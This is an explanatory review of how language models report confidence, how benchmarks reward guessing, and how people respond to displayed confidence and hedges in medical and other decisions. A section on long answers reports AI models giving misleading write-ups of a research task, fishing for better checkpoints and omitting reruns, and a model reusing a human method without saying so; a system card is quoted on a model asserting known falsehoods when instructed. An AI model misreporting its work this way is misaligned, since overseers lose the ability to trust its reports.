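A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens it picks can serve as a confidence score. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, multiplying them gives 0.405 for the whole answer. Long answers get low values simply because they are long, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here corresponds to 0.74 per token. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for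 Free?* (2026), this average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with only a billion parameters.

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. "15 June" and "June 15" are the same answer but share the probability, so each can get a low value even when the date is in no doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies restrict access to these probabilities in their commercial models, so outsiders often cannot see them.

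Any user can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work on models trained with human feedback in which the stated percentages were more reliable than the token probabilities. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the model gives the percentage after its reasoning and answer. A plausible but mistaken chain of reasoning could therefore raise the percentage. The wording of the request also matters, according to earlier research that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite. Some models also use very little of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so a confidence gate at 40% would treat almost every answer the same way as a gate at 70%.

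A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Free-text answers first have to be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy, an earlier method cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), does this and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

Two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show where agreement between repeated answers helps detect errors and where it fails. DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The disagreement would have exposed the guessing. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, though the right answer is 1. One of those answers must have come up at least five times, so the agreement rate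 would have been at least 50% for a wrong answer.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activity inside the network whether the model's answer is right. Training it requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, and a probe trained on history questions may fail on chemistry. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which uses probes on models that forecast events, points out that a probe can be calibrated without discriminating, or the reverse.

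A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can therefore usually check only the stated percentages and the agreement between repeated answers.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known measurement of a language model's calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce answers that score well.

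Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, reprint the two plots and explain why the first looks so good. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. Suppose the model gives too much probability, in total, to the statements it rates as likely. Let $\delta$ be the size of this excess, and let $\hat{p}_s$ be the model after somebody multiplies the probabilities of those statements by $s$ and rescales everything to add up to 1. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the average penalty, then

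$$\delta=\left|\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly different $s$ would reduce the penalty, so training that can make such a simple adjustment should leave $\delta$ small. The argument covers only one dividing line between likely and unlikely statements, so a small $\delta$ is a weaker result than a low ECE. The argument also stops applying once developers train the model for something other than predicting text.

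Good calibration at this stage does not prevent false statements. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers with a date, the reader sees "15 June" with no sign that the other 364 were equally likely. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", so they reject the common view that hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) are inevitable in every language model. They attribute the failure of later training to teach this reply to the way developers grade models.

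### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing never scores worse than "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, so a company that picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that always guesses.

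Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores conversations from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that includes made-up information. They argue that new tests for hallucination will not help much while the tests that companies compete on still reward guessing.

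Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold $t$ into the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model gains by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

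| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their own formula gives 3. A cost of 2 would make guessing pay from 67% upwards.)

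Stating the threshold matters because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, and developers would not agree on one hidden penalty. If the instructions give the threshold, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Repeating the test at several thresholds would also show roughly how confident the model is on each question. A model that answers at thresholds of 50% and 75% but declines at 90% has in effect reported a confidence between 75% and 90%.

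The argument explains a lack of abstention better than it explains inflated percentages. Under the usual grading, a model that guesses scores the same whether it adds "30% sure" or "99% sure", because nobody grades the number. Something else must push the percentages up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but lists further causes of overconfidence, including training on human feedback that rewards confident replies whether or not they are right. If that is correct, new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the problem.

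Later experiments have tested whether models can follow a confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, the option to abstain. Across 1,000 trials with no threshold in the instructions, the model was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was 38.6%. That would be the best policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points, so the model's default was closer to what suits an exam than to the caution a clinic would want. When given a threshold, the model responded to it but gave too little weight to its own confidence. Raising the threshold by 10 percentage points had about the same effect as lowering confidence by 15, when the two changes should have had equal effects point for point. A company that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt therefore cannot assume that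 the model will apply that figure.

Models can be trained to say when they are unsure. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, the researchers computed a model's token probabilities on a set of questions, then retrained it to reply "I'm not sure" where they were low and to keep its own answers to the rest. The method needs no answer key, but it depends on how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.86 at best, so some right answers will be replaced with "I'm not sure" and some confident errors will remain.

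### Short questions

ConfidenceBench tests the percentages that models state as their confidence. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the recall of single words from famous books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers put the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

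| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This comparison is unfair to them because a perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than 0.1875. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Only a score above 0.25 proves miscalibration by itself, because no calibrated model can do worse than that. Flash-Lite scored 0.367, well above that limit.

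Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer reached nearly the same Brier score in different ways. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by attaching 82.7% to every answer. Its actual percentages improved on that score by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which would have scored 0.208 by the same method, and the volunteer's actual percentages halved that score. The volunteer's confidence was therefore a much better guide to which answers were right, and Gemini made up the difference by answering more questions correctly. One person with a search engine is a weak basis for comparing people with models, but the calculation shows why a Brier score should always be reported with accuracy.

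Confidence varied with the type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on calculations. Overconfidence on spatial puzzles and word recall accounted for most of Flash-Lite's error. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually reported 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which suggests that some of the wrong options could be ruled out.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a model might state 80% confidence on an equal number of easy and hard questions, then get 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but people asking the hard questions would get a confidence figure 15 percentage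 points too high.

More reasoning seems to improve the confidence percentages models give more than it improves abstention. GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard effort than at low effort, with no further gain at high effort. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them less willing to abstain. The two results are compatible because the first comes from varying how long a finished model reasons, while the second concerns how developers train models.

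Models can also refuse to answer for reasons other than low confidence. Most of the refusals in ConfidenceBench came on word recall, where OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models often declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. A raw abstention rate would have treated these refusals as signs of low confidence. ConfidenceBench instead scored every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

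OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the published evidence on them is mostly about abstention. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which weighs recalling facts against inventing them. It also came first on accuracy, but only 15th on how often a model abstains when it would otherwise answer wrongly. A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions shows how these rankings are compatible.

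| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 700 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Cautious | 450 | 50 | 500 | 400 | 300 |

The bold model gives a wrong answer to two-thirds of the questions it cannot get right, but it answers so many more questions correctly that it still scores higher than the cautious model when the penalty for an error is one point. The cautious model scores higher when the penalty is three points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%.

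Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The card also describes it as more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it "knows to be false" when a developer's instructions ask for this and the harm seems low. A company that builds a product on such a model could therefore make its answers less honest with a few lines of instructions.

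Calibration on medical questions needs to be measured separately, because ConfidenceBench has no medical category and cites other 2026 research in which calibration varied significantly by subject. If the pattern of overconfidence on hard questions holds in medicine, stated confidence will be most inflated for rare diseases and unusual drug combinations, where patients are least able to check it. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas a patient may not mention that the pain spreads to the left arm. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time on well-described cases could therefore still be badly overconfident when it answers questions typed by patients.

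### One try and sixteen

A model that reports 97% confidence in one answer may still be unable to do the same kind of task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference between confidence and reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The set is deliberately hard for models, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

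The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, the same five answered every variant in a family correctly on all four tries for 85.8% of families. If the 16 attempts were independent and each had a 97% chance of success, the figure would be 61%. The errors must therefore cluster in particular families, much as a pedestrian detector's errors cluster in neighbouring frames, so the single-try figure alone is not enough to calculate the 85.8%.

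Kelly and colleagues measured whether answers were right or wrong and did not ask for confidence, but their result still matters for confidence reporting. A company that wants software to read thousands of similar invoices needs to know how likely the model is to handle that kind of invoice every time, while a percentage attached to one answer covers only that answer. Repetition could reveal some of the weak spots. The same five models solved every family when they needed only one success in four tries, so asking again, or in slightly different words, would have produced conflicting answers in at least some of the families they failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

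### Long answers

A percentage attached to a multiple-choice answer has a clear meaning because the answer is either right or wrong. A reply to a patient about a medicine might contain 20 claims, and "95% sure" could refer to each claim or to the whole reply. If the claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole reply has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. For the whole reply to have a 95% chance, each claim would need a 99.7% chance. The patient cannot tell which meaning is intended, and may care only about the dose.

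Testers can split a reply into claims and check each one against its own confidence, but the result depends on how they split it, and a model can improve its average by adding obvious facts. Estimates of uncertainty can also get worse when a question has several valid answers, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who cite MAQA, a 2025 study of such questions.

Checking claims one by one also misses what a reply leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a clear example. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

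Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it. That fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for Sol's technique slowing down training and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, and picking the best of these can make a useless method look good by chance. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described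 the methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work.

The write-ups gave the misleading overall impression that the project had succeeded, though Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue. Someone checking them sentence by sentence might have agreed with most of the sentences, and the models could have attached a high and accurate confidence to each. To catch the problem, a tester would have to ask the models how confident they were in a specific event, such as "an independent team that repeats this once will see at least half of the reported gain", and then have a team repeat the work. Epoch's staff had to check every result themselves.

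This evidence comes from a handful of runs on one research problem, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. But other evidence points the same way. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding that method and did not mention doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which people used the model for difficult research. The card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and reports that it overrated small variations on existing work. "Calibrated" here reflects the evaluators' judgement, since they had no stated percentages to compare with outcomes.

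### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and reading the results. When an agent reports its confidence at one step, it could mean confidence in that step or in the whole task. These can differ widely, because an agent can recover from a wrong step, or take 30 sensible steps towards a goal it misunderstood. Someone deciding when a person should intervene mostly needs to know whether the current attempt will succeed.

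*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state, at every step, how likely its attempt at a task was to succeed. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household that it controls through text. The researchers ran each task several times, recorded which attempts succeeded, and rewarded the agent according to how close its stated confidence at each step was to the final outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. Training also made confidence in the early steps better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, and improved results when the agent acted only on attempts with high enough confidence.

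Most of that gain came from recognising hard tasks. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder, though there was some early signal in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine out of ten attempts at one task and one out of ten at another, and always states 90% confidence for the first and 10% for the second. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.90, both excellent. But when an attempt at the first task goes wrong, the stated confidence is still 90%, so nobody gets a warning. A company could use this kind of confidence to decide which tasks to give an agent, but a supervisor couldn't use it to decide when to interrupt one.

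*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes using the whole record of a run, including how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed from step to step. This method might detect a run that is going wrong. But it needs complete runs that people have marked as successes or failures, and the paper identifies their cost as a basic obstacle.

The computing and researcher time that runs require also limits anyone who wants to check an agent's calibration. To confirm that runs with a stated 90% confidence succeed between about 85% and 95% of the time, a tester needs roughly 140 independent runs in that band alone. This is easy for a household game, but for projects the size of Epoch's it would take 420,000 hours of processor time, and a researcher would have to work out after each run whether it had really succeeded.

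## What people do when shown a confidence level

Even if a developer paid for all those runs and confirmed that its agent's stated 90% was accurate, the figure would prevent harm only if people made better decisions with it than without it. The human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires depends on this too. To test whether confidence levels improve decisions, researchers have given people a task and an AI's advice, and shown some of them a confidence level as well.

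### Income predictions with a calibrated score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and made a prediction. They then received information from an AI and chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

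Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern also held among workers who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction.

Showing the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve people's final accuracy. Working alone, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. A low score correctly led people to rely more on themselves, but their own answers were no better than the AI's. When the score was high, people usually agreed with the AI already, so the score could change few of their answers. With only 36 workers per group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

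Instead of a score, another nine workers saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no visible effect on when they followed the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more advice but didn't improve their performance more than confidence estimates alone did.

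### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, tested hedges expressed in words. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up, and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot with web search, four of them right and four wrong. In two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

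| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI.

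The gain is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of the rest, which is not a significant difference. The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful with all the answers, without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

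General caution helped because this AI was wrong half the time, but it could do harm with a more accurate AI. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy on the hedged questions by about nine points.

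### What people think a model knows

A hedge is informative only if it follows the model's own confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this with 301 people and three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates reached only about 0.60. People also overestimated the models' accuracy.

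The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the stated certainty. They also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at spotting wrong answers. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the two matched. People's estimates in those cases were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

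However, their decisions were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it with a correct one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

### Badly calibrated and more detailed displays

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and varied only its stated confidence. In groups of 42, people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer.

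| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy over people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced the benefit by about 40%. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, and only 29% of those with the underconfident one. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 new participants, telling them about any miscalibration and giving them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected good advice, so results did not improve significantly. Warning people that a score runs high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it. Every group saw a confidence level,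 so the experiment does not show whether a badly calibrated score is worse than none.

A single percentage can also hide where in an answer the doubt lies. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group saw either no uncertainty, one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or words shaded by their token probabilities. People could open links or search the web before deciding.

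None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without one and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When people saw uncertainty for each step, they opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and also searched the web less. Some apparently treated the breakdown as a check. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers based on how good the uncertainty estimates were. They suggest that overconfident estimates may partly explain the result, and most products would have the same problem.

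Showing a confidence level can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs for high-stakes decisions and found that people performed significantly better when they saw the AI's confidence, though some doubted whether they should trust the number.

### When a confidence level can help

A simple calculation explains much of this disagreement. Take a group of cases to which an AI gives the same confidence. Let $e$ be the share of its answers that are wrong, $q$ the share of those errors that a person would correct, and $r$ the share of right answers that the person would spoil. Review changes the share of right answers by

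$$e\,q-(1-e)\,r$$

which is positive only if $e$ is greater than $r/(q+r)$. People without AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment were right on 64.7% of the questions the AI got wrong, and wrong on 22.1% of those it got right. For them the limit is about 25%. Review by such people would improve a group of answers of which 35% are wrong, but would make a group with 10% errors worse.

A confidence level helps people only if it identifies doubtful cases they could not have spotted themselves, and only if they can check those cases. Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not meet the second condition, because people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that people who had not watched a video mostly accepted a deceptive AI's answers about it, and that they stayed as confident as before even though their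 accuracy fell sharply. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same tendency in medicine, where users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

Checking also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge added about 23 seconds to a question that otherwise took less than two minutes. An online participant can spare that time, but a nurse with a full ward may not be able to.

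People can also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants correctly answered 37.0% of a difficult set of questions on their own. Seeing the AI's answers raised their score only to 49.8%, even though the researchers told them that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. They would have scored far higher by accepting every answer from an AI that accurate. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy was evidently not enough to make them follow its advice.

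### Words, percentages and what the answer is

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
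| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on answers that began with "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" at very different rates, though a developer might use the two phrases interchangeably. They relied on "I would answer it's", which states no confidence, as often as on "fairly sure". A model that answers without stating its confidence will therefore seem fairly sure to many readers.

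People may also misunderstand why a hedge is there. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 thought they meant that the AI could not answer the question properly. A few thought the hedges were there to avoid liability, or because the developer had restricted medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has no reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

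Users shown a percentage may not know which cases it refers to. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by naming the comparison group and giving confidence as a number "out of 10". They chose this format because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

The effect of a confidence level also depends on what the person is asked to believe. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) had people assess statements that an AI had labelled truthful or deceptive at five levels of confidence. Participants wrongly rejected confident judgments that somebody was lying. A fraud investigator might therefore ignore a well-calibrated 95% confidence level that a doctor would accept for a fracture diagnosis.

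### Clinicians and automation bias

Doctors should be better than online workers at checking doubtful cases. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. The radiologists then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced a neural network, followed by its prediction and certainty. Their accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% once they had also seen the prediction and certainty.

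The network alone was right about 73% of the time, slightly less often than the radiologists, yet it improved their work. This is possible only if the network and the radiologists made partly different errors, a condition the income task did not meet. But the radiologists saw the prediction and the certainty together, so the gain may have come from the prediction. They reported that a certainty of 70% to 80%, with a plausible heatmap, led them to revise a diagnosis. In effect, they set their own confidence threshold, using certainties based on the network's raw classification scores, which may not have been calibrated.

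AI advice can help clinicians overall while leading them into some new errors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI advice led inexperienced doctors to correct their diagnoses in 4.1% of patients and to abandon correct ones in 1.5%. Automation bias is much clearer when researchers deliberately supply wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

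Training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

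None of these experiments varied the displayed confidence level while keeping the advice the same, but they suggest what happens when a confident output is wrong. A score of 95% gives the reader a reason to trust the system, as Dratsch and colleagues' ten correct suggestions did. People are then least likely to check the errors with the highest confidence. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* illustrates the risk. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their own confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. The aid's developers plan to show its certainty beside each label.

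Kim and colleagues' results give little support for the related worry that hedging some answers makes people trust the others too much. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

### Showing confidence or routing doubtful cases

A system can use a confidence gate to send doubtful cases to a reviewer instead of showing confidence to everyone. For this to help, the reviewer has to know something the AI does not, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, sending participants the cases at any confidence level would have lowered accuracy.

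Routing also depends on discrimination, which is modest in language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time must discard over half its valid answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. At that threshold, reviewers would receive at least 600 of every 1,000 answers, most of them correct.

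Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between gating outputs by confidence and displaying the confidence to users. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, a gate at 0.9 accepts 600, of which 60 are wrong, and holds back 400, of which 140 are wrong. The table assumes that people react to these outputs as the study's participants did to the AI's answers, and that the hedges are in the first person.

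| Arrangement | Right answers | Questions people work on |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 800 | 0 |
| People alone | 753 | 1,000 |
| People see every AI answer, without hedges | 774 | 1,000 |
| People see every AI answer, with hedges on the doubtful 400 | 829 | 1,000 |
| AI decides 600, people decide 400 without seeing its answer | 833 | 400 |
| AI decides 600, people decide 400 with its hedged answer | 845 | 400 |

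The last three results are too close to rank, because Kim and colleagues' estimates have standard errors of several points and come from an AI that was wrong half the time. The difference in workload is much clearer. At two minutes a question, reviewing everything takes 33 hours and reviewing only the doubtful cases takes 13.

Routing saves this time but lets the 60 confident errors through unreviewed. With display, people would correct about 26 of them but would also change about 42 of the 540 right answers to wrong ones. Display would still be worthwhile if missing an error did far more harm than changing a right answer, as with a tenfold overdose. A hospital might then have people review every dose and use routing for appointment letters.

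Both arrangements can cause alert fatigue, in which people who receive many warnings stop responding to them carefully. Of the 400 doubtful outputs, 260 are right, so a reviewer finds no error in about two of every three. The Epic sepsis alerts at Michigan were wrong more often, as 88% of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The calculation above assumes that the reviewer is as careful with the last case as with the first.

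### Short experiments and long use

Participants answered eight questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 40 in Zhang and colleagues', too few for alert fatigue to develop as it might over months of work. Mistakes cost them a few cents or nothing. The AI was wrong far more often than most products would be. A radiologist who sees an error once a month may become less watchful than one who sees 12 in an afternoon, so the experiments could understate automation bias. They could also overstate it, because participants could not ask a colleague or order another test.

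*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on how warnings about chatbots affect people seeking health information, acknowledges similar limits. Participants read scripted conversations and saw the warning only once, and the results may not apply to people with little digital or health knowledge, who may need the warning most. Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users typed next and mostly leave out what users believed or decided.

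A field trial gives some reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot. The doctors could still have adopted individual errors from it without changing their notes much overall.

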